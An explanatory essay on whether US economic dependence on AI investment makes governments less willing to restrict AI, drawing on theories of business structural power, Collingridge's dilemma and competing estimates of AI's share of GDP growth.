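# Economic dependence on AI and the political cost of slowing it down

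## The argument that dependence on AI protects it from regulation

Artificial intelligence has become a large source of investment and stock-market wealth, above all in the United States. Some investors and officials, and some of the industry's critics, now argue that the more a country depends on AI, the less willing its government will be to apply a brake. Dependence here means the growth, household wealth and public revenue that the country would lose if AI activity shrank. A brake is any government measure that slows the building, training or deployment of AI, from a county's limit on data centers to a national halt. But AI is also unpopular, and its growth gives people more reasons to want brakes.

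David Sacks, a venture capitalist, has made the argument both while working in the White House and since leaving. On 24 November 2025, as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, he posted on X that AI-related investment made up half of US economic growth. "A reversal would risk recession," he added, as quoted in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. He was citing a Wall Street Journal report, according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025). The post coincided with the launch of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to boost innovation with AI.

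Some readers took Sacks's November post as a hint about public money. Weeks earlier Sarah Friar, the finance chief of OpenAI, had suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure and then backed away from the idea. The Open Markets Institute, which opposes any rescue of the industry, sees both statements as early groundwork for a bailout. The day after his post, Sacks replied that he had already opposed a bailout and did not think the industry needed one. The post was not mainly about regulation, since AI investment can also reverse because investors lose faith, without any government action.

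The second statement, about deliberately stopping AI, came from Sacks on 3 May 2026, some weeks after he left the adviser's post. He wrote that polls might show AI to be unpopular but that economic growth was popular, and that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." He was still on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as Suresh (2026) notes in *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*. Official figures had just put first-quarter growth at an annual rate of 2%, and Sacks credited AI with 75% of it. Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, gets roughly the same share by counting all business investment in computers, software and research. Bove also recounts that Sacks had made the same argument to lawmakers at a meeting late in his time as adviser, when he attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage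 that would do to our economic growth."

Taken literally, the May claim goes further than its evidence supports. If 2% growth lost 75% of its value, the economy would still grow by 0.5%, which is weak but not a halt, unless falling share prices and job losses spread the damage. The post also conflates investment in AI with progress in AI. A country could stop training more capable models and keep using the ones it has. Investment and progress are still linked, because much of the current building boom is based on the assumption that models will keep improving.

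### Four premises

The full argument needs four premises:

1. Growth, household wealth and public revenue come to depend on AI.
2. Officials avoid measures that endanger what they depend on.
3. The industry's political resources grow with the industry.
4. These effects are at least as strong as the growing public demand for brakes.

If all four hold, brakes become no more likely as AI grows, and may become less likely.

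The first premise partly describes the present and partly forecasts the future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that in the long run, if AI systems come to do a large share of all work, states will draw less of their tax revenue from citizens' labor and more from the profits that AI generates. The second premise rests on older theories of business power, according to which officials anticipate investors' reactions even when nobody lobbies them.

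The political economist Steven Callander gives the clearest statement of the third premise in *Regulating AI* (2025), which describes a race between policymakers' learning and the industry's political power. Policymakers learn what harm a technology does mostly by watching people use it, so they learn faster when the industry grows faster. But growth also gives the industry more political power, and by the time a policymaker knows which rule to write, she may no longer be able to pass it. According to Callander, how much political power an industry gets from its market size depends on how many votes it and its suppliers hold, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and whether the votes are in places that decide elections. AI companies have plenty of money but not much public sympathy. Callander also thinks policymakers can limit how much political power the industry gains as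 it grows, for instance by giving an independent agency authority over AI early, or by keeping the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts with many jobs and an appealing message.

Most of the disagreement should be about premise 4. As an invented example, public anger alone might raise the chance of a national AI safety law from 20% to 50% over three years, while dependence and lobbying lower it by 10 points, to 40%. The first three premises would then be true, but the law would still have become twice as likely. Without premise 4, the argument shows only that there are fewer brakes on AI than the same level of hostility would have produced in an economy less dependent on it, not that the industry is getting safer from regulation.

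There is still a reasonable case for premise 4. Callander, following the economist Mancur Olson, advises people predicting policy to look less at opinion polls and more at the strength of the organized groups on each side. Officials can ignore a voter who dislikes AI but will not change her vote over it. On this view, widespread but weak hostility to AI has little influence against a few companies that care about nothing else. The premise then depends on whether the hostility becomes organized, or strong enough to decide votes.

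### Two feedback loops

Feedback occurs when the result of a process affects the process itself. Negative feedback counteracts a change and positive feedback amplifies it; the words don't mean bad and good here. A thermostat normally provides negative feedback, because it turns the heating off when the room warms up, and the temperature settles. If it were wired backwards, it would provide positive feedback, because a warm room would turn the heating on and get even warmer.

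The argument about dependence describes a positive loop, the entrenchment feedback:

According to this argument, as AI grows, the economy depends on it more and the AI industry gets richer. Officials then become less willing to slow AI down, and they face stronger opposition when they try. This leads to fewer or weaker restrictions, which let AI grow further and the cycle repeat.

Public hostility produces a negative loop, the backlash feedback:

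As AI grows, more people feel or fear harm from it, and hostility toward it increases. Officials then have more to gain by proposing measures to slow it. Governments adopt more of these measures, or stronger ones, and AI growth slows.

In the entrenchment loop, the first arrow is strong because so much money is already committed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. It argues that this money is a bet on speed, so those who committed it will resist a slowdown. The last arrow is weaker than it looks, because removing brakes on AI increases growth only where those brakes were limiting it. If electricity or chips are holding AI back, defeating a regulation changes little.

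The doubtful link in the backlash loop is the one from hostility to political gain, for Olson's reason. Accidents could strengthen that link quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible routes to superhuman AI, treats backlash, accidents, regulation and deliberate slowdown as one coupled system. It suggests that a large, visible accident could make further scaling politically or legally infeasible even where it remained affordable. It also says that economic and political interests, and competition between states, might override the pressure to slow down. It does not say whether these forces are stronger than that pressure, and it calls how much each such bottleneck matters an open research question.

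Positive feedback amplifies falls as well as rises. If AI investment shrank for reasons unrelated to regulation, dependence and industry money would shrink too, and brakes would become easier to pass, which could shrink investment further. The loops also feed each other. Every brake that entrenchment prevents allows more AI growth, and with it more of whatever people dislike about AI, so hostility can build up while bills keep failing.

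### Four kinds of brake

Dependence on AI is likely to protect the industry more against measures that put more growth and wealth at risk.

Local building limits threaten very little of the economic activity that depends on AI. A county that refuses a data center loses some tax revenue and construction work, but the developer can often build elsewhere, and there is little effect on the national economy. The local benefits of a large data center also drop substantially once construction ends, according to Brookings Institution researchers whom Bove cites. National dependence on AI becomes relevant only if so many places refuse that developers run out of sites.

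Charges and cost-sharing rules let construction continue but change who pays for it. Trump promised in his State of the Union speech that AI's expansion would not raise local electricity prices. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Will Regulating AI Cripple AI Stocks?* (2026) points out that if that became a rule, AI companies would have to bring their own power to the regions where they build. Dependence may even make such measures more attractive, since a government that relies on an industry for money has a motive to take more from it, up to the point where investment leaves.

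It is harder to say how the argument applies to safety and liability duties, because their cost depends on how they are designed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to weaken state AI rules, on the ground that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation," Fortune (2026) reported. Sacks also opposed state rules. Yet by September 2026 he was telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own, and he preferred product liability to government approval of models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He still dismissed the fears about AI as "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from the same week. Liability also slows AI development, but only slightly. It makes companies pay for harm after it happens and leaves today's investment alone, so someone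 who fully agrees with the May statement can still support it. The European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

Sacks's warning best fits limits on training or a general halt, though even these would vary in how much economic harm they did. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He starts from a regime that bans training runs above a set amount of computing power but lets people keep using existing models. That would spare businesses that already run on AI and hurt investments that assume better models. The harm would grow if governments waited, because once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, they must also monitor the computers that could run it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, rates society's dependence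 on AI as difficult to reverse but the influence of AI companies as reversible, and says each makes the other's effects worse. He also acknowledges that job losses could cancel some of the public support that dependence brings.

### Actual and perceived dependence

Officials base their decisions on what they believe slowing AI would cost, and the actual cost becomes clear only afterwards. Several economic writers think it would be smaller than Sacks suggests. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) points out that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, calculates that even a $10 trillion fall in share values would probably not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession.

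If they are right, premise 1 is weaker than its proponents claim, but premise 2 can survive, because fear of a recession deters officials whether or not the recession would come. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that OpenAI stands to gain more from this fear than from an actual bailout, after which investors might never trust it again. The belief that OpenAI's failure would bring down the stock market helps the company every day, because it makes withdrawing government support politically harder. The belief works best when left unspoken. When Friar mentioned a backstop, people began to check the reasoning, which Leicht finds weak. OpenAI employs few people, and most of them live in California, where their votes don't decide national elections. Much of the promised spending has not happened yet, and other users could take over the data centers that exist.

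People also consider AI important because of gains that nobody has received yet. Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned at a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026 that regulation could limit AI's economic impact. A country can forgo future gains without losing anything it now has, and voters tend to punish losses more than missed opportunities, so officials have less to fear from such a warning than from a threatened recession.

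The AI industry's opponents disagree about how much the economy depends on it. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Sacks, writes that AI has come to look like "an irremovable tumor on the American economy." The Open Markets Institute argues that the industry is not vital to the economy. The second position is more useful to anyone who wants to slow AI down, because describing the industry as irremovable also gives officials a reason to leave it alone.

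### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The idea that a technology becomes harder to control as a society builds around it predates the AI boom. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that control is extremely difficult, according to a passage quoted by the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. Anyone could have altered the car's design in 1908, but people could not have foreseen its effect on city air. Decades later the effects were obvious, but so much else had grown up around the car that changing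 it meant changing those things too.

Collingridge also asked which technologies become most entrenched. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list his warning signs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. At least two of these, large units and heavy capital costs, apply to large AI data centers. Collingridge found a self-reinforcing pattern in electricity planning, the "hedging circle." Planners built power stations to meet generous demand forecasts, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the resulting demand seemed to prove the forecasts right. AI could follow the same course if companies build capacity ahead of need and businesses then reorganize around it.

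The dilemma fits AI imperfectly. Croy objects that most technologies fall between ignorance and rigidity, where people can predict some effects with some confidence. AI is one of these, since researchers, officials and the companies themselves argued about its dangers well before the current investment boom. Control can also still come in Collingridge's late stage. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests the dilemma against forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that advocates of control often fail once or twice and then win, as a growing industry makes the harm harder to deny and engineers make the remedy cheaper. For example, industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards.

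That record separates three outcomes that the argument about dependence tends to treat as one. Dependence might make restrictions on AI less likely ever to pass, weaken them, or only delay them. In a forecast that counts AI laws over the next two years, a delay would look like a victory for the industry, and weakening would not show up at all unless the forecast considered what the laws require. How much a delay matters depends on the harm. The law review article calls its pattern a success only if nature is forgiving, with no sudden collapse or irreversible damage while the rules catch up. Smog fits that condition because it clears once cars run cleaner. Barnett argues that nobody can yet verify the deletion of every copy of a trained model, so a limit on training that arrives after a catastrophically dangerous model exists comes too late to serve its purpose.

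## Why governments avoid measures that investors might punish

The second premise is that officials avoid measures that endanger the growth and revenue they depend on. The best-known explanations come from the political scientist Charles Lindblom and the sociologist Fred Block. Both wrote about business investment in general, decades before the AI boom, so their theories need some adjustment to fit a single industry.

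### A threat that nobody has to make

Lindblom's essay "The Market as Prison" (1982) starts from the point that governments can't order companies to invest. A government can order a company to fit a filter to its chimney, but if it wants the company to build another factory, it has to make investing attractive. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) gives two examples of policies that some voters would like but no party would really adopt: doubling the minimum wage overnight and imposing the strictest possible environmental rules. Unemployment would rise and money would leave the country. Lindblom calls such effects punishments, but business owners can cause them just by looking after their own companies, without intending to punish anyone.

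Block set out the mechanism in more detail in a 1977 essay, republished with a new epilogue as Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. It has five steps:

1. Private owners decide how much to invest, and their decisions largely determine how active the economy is.
2. Officials need a reasonably active economy, whatever their politics. Their tax revenue and their ability to borrow depend on it, and voters turn against governments that preside over slumps.
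3. Owners invest more when they trust the general political and economic climate. Block calls this trust business confidence. It depends on such things as whether taxes are likely to rise and whether agencies interfere with companies.
4. A measure that damages business confidence reduces investment, and then jobs and revenue.
5. Officials foresee this, so they drop the measure or never propose it.

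Block's explanation does not rely on lobbying. He knew that companies lobby and donate, but he considered this "the icing on the cake." He thought even conspiracies against reforming governments were mostly unnecessary, and he described how such a government could fall without one. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the country's money. The government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange, which frighten domestic companies into investing less. Unemployment rises and the government loses support. Block based this sequence partly on Chile under Salvador Allende in the early 1970s.

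Block also thinks business confidence is short-sighted, because it can fall in response to reforms that would help business in the long run. Investors might therefore value AI companies less because of a safety rule, even if the rule made a ruinous accident less likely. And because officials need investment, they have a reason to promote it as well as to avoid harming it. Block's theory suggests that governments will offer data centers tax breaks and faster permits, and adopt few measures that would slow AI down.

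The theory allows for governments sometimes acting against business. Thomas Paster, who studies employers and the welfare state, asks how, if employers are so privileged, capitalist countries came to adopt social benefits and workers' rights that cost employers money. Block argues that officials also fear popular unrest, and that their own power grows when the state takes on more tasks. Under enough pressure they make concessions, but they choose the forms that investors object to least. If the same holds for AI, governments would favor charges and reporting duties over a halt.

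Governments can make larger reforms when they have less reason to fear a drop in investment. Block names major wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction as such periods. In a war, military production keeps the economy busy and governments control the movement of capital. In a depression, investment has already collapsed, so owners have little left to withhold. In his 2020 epilogue for Jacobin, Block gives the example of Franklin Roosevelt, who could take the United States off the gold standard in 1933 and appoint a friend and neighbor with no background in finance as Treasury secretary. Investors would normally have moved their capital abroad, but the rest of the world looked even less safe. Investors regain their influence once recovery begins.

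The sociologist Theda Skocpol (1980), who studied the same years, argued that theories like Block's give too little weight to state and party organizations as independent causes of what governments do. If she is right, a crash in AI shares would not by itself produce strong AI regulation. That would also require an agency able to write and enforce the rules, and a party that wanted them.

A bigger difficulty in applying these theories to AI is that Lindblom and Block describe the power of investors as a whole, but investors don't all have the same interest in AI. A factory owner who competes with data centers for electricity, or a builder who competes with them for electricians, might invest more if AI companies invested less. A policy that slows AI threatens general business confidence only if the industry is large enough for its losses to spread, or if investors see the policy as a sign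 that other industries will be restricted next.

### Taxes in force and taxes expected

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined whether a strong version of the theory, in which the limits hold whoever wins elections, is logically sound. They used a formal model with owners of capital, wage earners and a government. Owners divide their profits between investment and their own consumption, aiming to get the most satisfaction from consumption over time. Wage earners live on wages and government transfers, and also want to consume as much as they can. The government sets taxes and transfers. The hardest case for the theory is a government that cares only about wage earners, because under the theory even that government should avoid taxing owners heavily.

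With the right taxes and transfers in force, private investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between the two groups. The tax that makes this possible applies to profits that owners take out of the business, but not to profits they reinvest.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose an owner can take out $100 this year, or invest it and take out $110 next year. If *t* is the tax rate on money taken out, she keeps:

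- 100 × (1 − *t*) if she takes the money now
- 110 × (1 − *t*) if she waits

Waiting a year earns her 10% whatever the tax rate is. At a rate of 50%, she chooses between $50 now and $55 next year, so the tax gives her no reason to invest less. (Being poorer could change how much she wants to save, but it doesn't in the simplest version of the model.) An ordinary 50% tax on all profits, by contrast, would leave her $50 to invest and then take half of the $5 it earned, cutting her return from 10% to 5%.

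Now suppose there is no tax this year, but the owner learns that the 50% tax on money taken out will start next year. She can have $100 now or $55 later, so she takes the money now. Once the tax is in force, the choice goes back to $50 or $55, and she does better by investing. This illustrates Przeworski and Wallerstein's second result, that a tax can reduce investment while people are waiting for it, even if it does no harm to investment after it starts.

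*Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995) extends the same two political scientists' earlier model by letting owners invest abroad. In this version, the option to move capital constrains governments much more only when investors expect taxes to rise. While taxes stay stable, governments can collect substantial sums from uninvested profits whether or not capital can move.

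Swank's *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* found that low business investment went together with cuts in corporate taxes in 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. This would be consistent with officials making concessions in response to weak investment, though the correlation could also arise because companies lobbied harder in bad years. The finding complicates Block's claim that slumps free governments from having to please investors. Possibly both are right, and officials become more protective of investors when investment weakens but less so after it has collapsed. In that case, a modest decline in AI spending would make governments less likely to slow AI down, and only a crash would make them more likely to do so.

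A tax on AI companies' payouts to shareholders would come close to the harmless tax in the model, but most measures to slow AI would not. A limit on training runs, for example, would reduce the return on new investment, and so discourage investment for as long as it was in force.

The second result applies more widely. Suppose a legislature spends two years debating a cap on the size of training runs. Anyone financing a data center for larger runs has to reconsider as soon as the bill looks likely to pass, perhaps long before it takes effect. The economic cost comes before any safety benefit, while legislators are still voting, so opponents can point to canceled projects as proof that the bill is destructive. Premise 2 should be strongest in the period before the cap takes effect.

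Some laws meant to slow AI would speed it up at first. If a law exempts everything that companies have built by its starting date, they have a reason to build faster before then. Investment would rise for a while, and so would the computing capacity that the law was meant to limit. Governments can reduce this rush by making a law apply from the day they announce it, as tax authorities often do when they close a loophole. A settled rule may also deter less investment than years of uncertainty about whether there will be one. If so, repeated failed attempts to pass an AI law could discourage some investment without restricting what companies build.

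### Telling structural power from instrumental power

Structural power is the influence a business has because officials fear what would happen if it cut investment. Instrumental power comes from political action, such as lobbying, donating and advertising. Companies usually have some of each, so it is hard to tell which one caused a bill to fail.

Britain saw an example of almost pure structural power in 2022. That September, the government of Liz Truss announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold British government bonds, which pushed up the cost of borrowing. Within four weeks the government had abandoned most of the cuts and Truss had resigned. Bondholders didn't need to lobby for the reversal, and many companies stood to gain from the cuts, which included canceling a planned rise in corporation tax. Block described the same mechanism,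 though the investors here were lenders rather than companies deciding whether to build.

American tax software is the reverse case, in which companies influenced policy by lobbying and nobody feared that a fall in their sales would cause a recession. In 2002 the Internal Revenue Service promised software companies that it would not build its own free filing service, and Intuit, which makes TurboTax, lobbied for years to preserve that arrangement.

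With AI, the two kinds of power often work together. When a lobbyist tells a governor that a new tax would send a data center to another state, the lobbying is instrumental power and the threat relies on structural power. If officials gave up a measure before any company had approached them, structural power is the better explanation. Such cases are hard to identify because a bill that nobody introduced has no voting record, and it may be missing simply because nobody wanted it. Counting defeated AI bills therefore misses part of the effect, while treating every missing law as evidence of it would make the theory impossible to refute. Comparing places with similar public opinion about AI but different levels of economic dependence on it would provide better evidence.

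Some writers use "structural power" in a different sense, taken from the international relations scholar Susan Strange, to mean the capacity to shape the framework within which others act. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies this idea to control over finance, cloud platforms, chips and standards. A company could have a great deal of this power over its customers, and over countries that rent its computers, without its own government fearing a recession. Herrera offers a conceptual framework and does not test how much such control affects regulation.

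### Public attention

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business has the most influence over policy when the public is paying little attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. He used newspaper coverage to gauge public attention. Takeover law is technical and most voters ignore it, so politicians tended to leave it to managers' associations and expert committees, and managers usually got what they wanted. In the Netherlands, for example, reformers in government and finance tried in the 1990s to weaken the legal devices that companies could use to block hostile buyers, but managers kept most of their protection.

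By contrast, French politicians passed rules on executive pay that managers opposed, even though the right was in power, after newspapers reported large payoffs to departing bosses. Culpepper argues that politicians lose no votes by deferring to business on an obscure question. Once voters are following the question, companies' expertise and access give them much less influence.

This limits Olson's point about organized groups, because officials can ignore weak public opinion only until the issue becomes major news. Data centers and job losses already get a lot of attention. Other AI questions, such as how to measure the computing power used in a training run or how quickly a company must report an accident, are as obscure as takeover law. A popular AI law could pass with wide publicity and then become much weaker while an agency writes the details.

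But Culpepper's evidence mostly concerns the advantages that companies get from expertise and access. Governments' fear of recession may not fade when voters pay attention, because voters fear recessions too. A company that can no longer win out of public view might still win by persuading voters that slowing AI would put them out of work.

### Policies that create defenders and policies that create opponents

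Dependence can also grow among people who have no stake in AI companies. *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), by the political scientist Paul Pierson, compares Margaret Thatcher's and Ronald Reagan's attempts to cut public spending and shows how policies create their own supporters. Thatcher's government made deep cuts in 1986 to Britain's earnings-related state pension, which had begun in 1978 and which few people had yet retired on. In the United States, Social Security had been paying monthly pensions for four decades when Reagan proposed cuts in 1981. Its recipients were numerous and well organized, and the Senate rejected the idea by 96 votes to 0.

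In Pierson's explanation, a benefit gives people something to lose and a reason to organize. People also make long-term plans around it, so the policy becomes harder to reverse every year. Private investment can have the same effects. A town may plan its school budget around taxes from a data center, and a utility may borrow to build power stations for the center. Herrera similarly writes that a technology becomes infrastructure when others organize their practices around it and can't replace it without major disruption.

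A company can build a data center much faster than thousands of hospitals and insurers can reorganize around AI, so construction spending may overstate how many people would currently defend the industry. That number could keep rising even after construction slowed.

Policies can also create opposition to themselves. Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver's "When Policies Undo Themselves" (2015) describes three ways this happens. A policy may impose unexpected losses on groups able to fight back. Ambitious politicians may point out to voters what they lose under the policy, which is effective because people mind losses more than they value equal gains. And alternatives that once seemed unrealistic may become available, giving opponents something specific to demand.

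All three could happen with AI. A state may attract data centers with tax breaks, and households may then blame the data centers for higher electricity bills. A candidate for governor can campaign on those bills, and if a neighboring state has made data centers pay for their own power lines, she can copy its law. Pierson's mechanism and this one can operate in the same town, where the school district wants the data center and the people living next to it don't. Which side wins depends partly on how many people each side has and whether they were organized before the dispute began.

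### Could AI companies carry out the threat?

Structural power depends on governments believing that they could lose investment, and some threats to leave are bluffs. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law then under negotiation. Within days he said that it had no plans to leave. The law passed, and OpenAI stayed. Smaller threats are easier to carry out, because delaying a product costs a company much less than abandoning a market of 450 million people. In 2024 Meta declined to release one of its new models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

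Moving investment out of the United States would be harder still. An AI company there depends on chips whose export the government can restrict, on power connections that took years to arrange, and on American customers and lenders. Lindblom also saw that business and government depend on each other. According to The New York Review of Books' review of his book *Politics and Markets*, he found no markets that operate without political protection.

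But companies can also reduce investment without leaving, by not building anything new. Money they have already spent weakens that threat. The economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between mining companies and the countries where they dug. Before a company opened a mine, it could demand generous terms. Afterward it couldn't take the mine away, and the government could raise the company's taxes. The owner of a finished data center is in a similar position, since even a heavily taxed one may be worth running. But its chips need replacing every few years, so the owner can bargain again much sooner than a mining company could. The government's position would improve most if investment slowed for other reasons and companies had little new spending left to withhold.

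States and cities are in a weaker position than national governments, because a company can leave them without leaving the country. Jacob Hacker and Pierson found this pattern in the history of American social policy. Before the 1930s, states made most of that policy, and each worried about losing employers to the others. The Depression shifted much of it to the federal government, which had less reason to worry. A similar imbalance appears in Germany. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates Lindblom's theory with Elon Musk's dealings with the state government of Brandenburg over a Tesla factory. This suggests that threats to leave should be more effective against state taxes and safety rules for AI than against federal ones. Limits on building data centers are a partial exception, because some places want the centers to go elsewhere.

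Officials may also misjudge the threat. They can't see what a law would do before passing it, and the companies that know most about their own plans have a motive to exaggerate. The political scientist Stephen Bell argues that structural power always works through what officials believe, so it can be stronger or weaker than the real economic danger warrants. A government could dismiss a real warning as a bluff and cause a downturn, which might make later governments more cautious than the facts required.

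### Conditions for strong structural power

A government is most likely to give up a brake for fear of lost investment when most of these conditions hold:

- The industry's investment supports a large share of current growth, jobs or public revenue, and voters would notice its loss before the next election.
- Other investment would not replace it quickly.
- The companies still have large investments to decide on, and could cancel or move them at little cost to themselves.
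- Officials believe that the brake would cause the loss, and expect voters to blame them for it.
- Many people outside the industry have planned their work, savings or budgets around it, and they are better organized than the people it harms.
- Few voters are following the measure, or those who are worry more about the economy than about the harm the measure would prevent.
- No war, depression or crash has already made investors' confidence matter less.

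## How much of US growth and household wealth rests on AI

Published estimates of AI's share of US economic growth range from close to zero to nearly all of it, sometimes for the same quarter. Economists agree that companies are investing heavily. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle raised their combined capital spending (money for lasting equipment and buildings) from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025 and expect to spend about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure equals about 2.4% of US GDP, though it covers the companies' spending worldwide. The estimates differ because economists count different parts of this spending over different periods. Premise 1 depends on how much the country would lose if AI activity shrank, which most of the well-known figures don't measure.

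### Three ways to count

The simplest figure is gross. An economist adds up the increase in spending on things like servers and data centers, and divides it by the increase in GDP, which is

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

AI spending counts toward GDP as investment, but most of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports are subtracted. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, so GDP stays the same. A net figure for AI's contribution to GDP leaves out the imported equipment.

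Suppose GDP grows by 2%, and AI investment contributes 1 percentage point of that before subtracting imports. If three quarters of the investment is spent on imported equipment, the net contribution is 0.25 points. AI's share of growth is then an eighth rather than a half, for the same data centers.

A counterfactual figure compares the economy with one in which the AI boom never happened. In that economy, the electricians who wire data centers would have done other work, and interest rates might have been lower. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes a data center project that bids up the price of heating and cooling contractors, and an investor who buys a boat with gains on Nvidia shares. Both push up prices now, whether or not AI raises productivity later. GlobeSt (2026) reported that Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, warned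 in February 2026 that demand from data centers could raise inflation for a time unless monetary policy offset it. If the Fed does offset it with higher interest rates, people build and buy fewer houses.

Suppose in the example that, without AI investment, lower interest rates would have added 0.1 point to growth through housing. Losing that investment would then reduce growth by 0.15 point, less than the net figure. But the counterfactual effect can also be larger than the net one, because the boom has raised share prices and shareholders spend some of their gains. Only the counterfactual figure measures dependence, and it is the hardest of the three to produce because nobody can observe the economy without AI.

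### Where the published figures belong

Sacks's 75% for early 2026 is a gross figure, which Bove breaks down as 1.52 of 2.0 percentage points. It counts computers, software and research, which companies were already buying plenty of before the AI boom.

Josh Bivens used similar categories in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, an early 2026 briefing for the Economic Policy Institute. Those categories added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to growth between 2007 and 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. Bivens attributes only the excess, about 0.35 points, to AI, and some of that spending went to imports. Sacks's figure also needs to be reduced for the categories' usual contribution and for imports. Subtracting three quarters of it for imports would be too much, because American companies do most of their software and research work in the US.

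AI's share of growth also depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows. If AI and everything else each add 1 percentage point, AI's share is 50%, but it would rise to 100% without any extra AI investment if everything else stagnated. This explains some of the highest figures. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, calculated in September 2025 that growth in the first half of the year would have been only 0.1% at an annual rate without information processing equipment and software. Those categories made up 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth.

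Estimates of AI's share of growth depend heavily on the period measured. The March draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) attributed essentially all growth in the last quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate of about one-fifth, but they measure growth over the whole year to that quarter, which was 2.2%. Growth within the quarter was weak, partly because of a government shutdown. Similarly, Sacks credited AI with 75% of growth in early 2026, while The Overshoot calculated that the five big cloud companies had contributed about 1 percentage point, or about a sixth, of the 6% increase in nominal GDP over the year to the same quarter.

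Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That would be 65% of total growth if the economy was growing at 2%. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported a lower share, a third, in August.

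AI's contribution to US growth looks much smaller after subtracting imports. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said early in 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to US growth in 2025, because so much of the money had added to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea instead. The economist Menzie Chinn compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), and finds that imports offset much of the investment. He writes that, leaving share prices aside, the end of the boom would be "close to a wash" for GDP if losing a dollar of investment and losing a dollar of imports have similar knock-on effects.

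| Estimate | Period | Size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, reporting Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | Gross; all information processing equipment and software |
| EPI | First half of 2025 | About 0.35 point | Excess over the 2007–2019 average, before imports |
| Wachter and Wachter | Year to the last quarter of 2025 | About one-fifth of 2.2% growth | AI spending over a full year |
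| Bove, for Sacks's claim | First quarter of 2026 | 1.52 of 2.0 points | Gross; computers, software and research |
| The Overshoot | Year to the first quarter of 2026 | About 1 of 6 points, with inflation included | Gross; five companies' capital spending |

### Furman's simulation

Furman returned to the subject in November 2026 with a counterfactual estimate. In Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, he used FRB/US, a model of the American economy that the Fed's staff have relied on for forecasts since 1996. It has 284 equations, covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. The simulation works like this:

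1. Furman adjusts the equations until the model reproduces the economy's actual history, quarter by quarter.
2. He defines the AI buildout as spending on computers, communication equipment and data center construction above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.
3. He assumes that 75% of it went on imports. The share is close to 90% for computers and 80% for communication equipment, but only about 10% for construction.
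4. He lets the Fed set interest rates by a fixed rule that responds to inflation and to how close the economy is to full capacity.
5. He changes the buildout, solves the model again and compares the two histories.

By the third quarter of 2026 the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point. The extra spending was worth 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which leaves 0.3. Higher interest rates roughly offset the further spending by people who earned that money.

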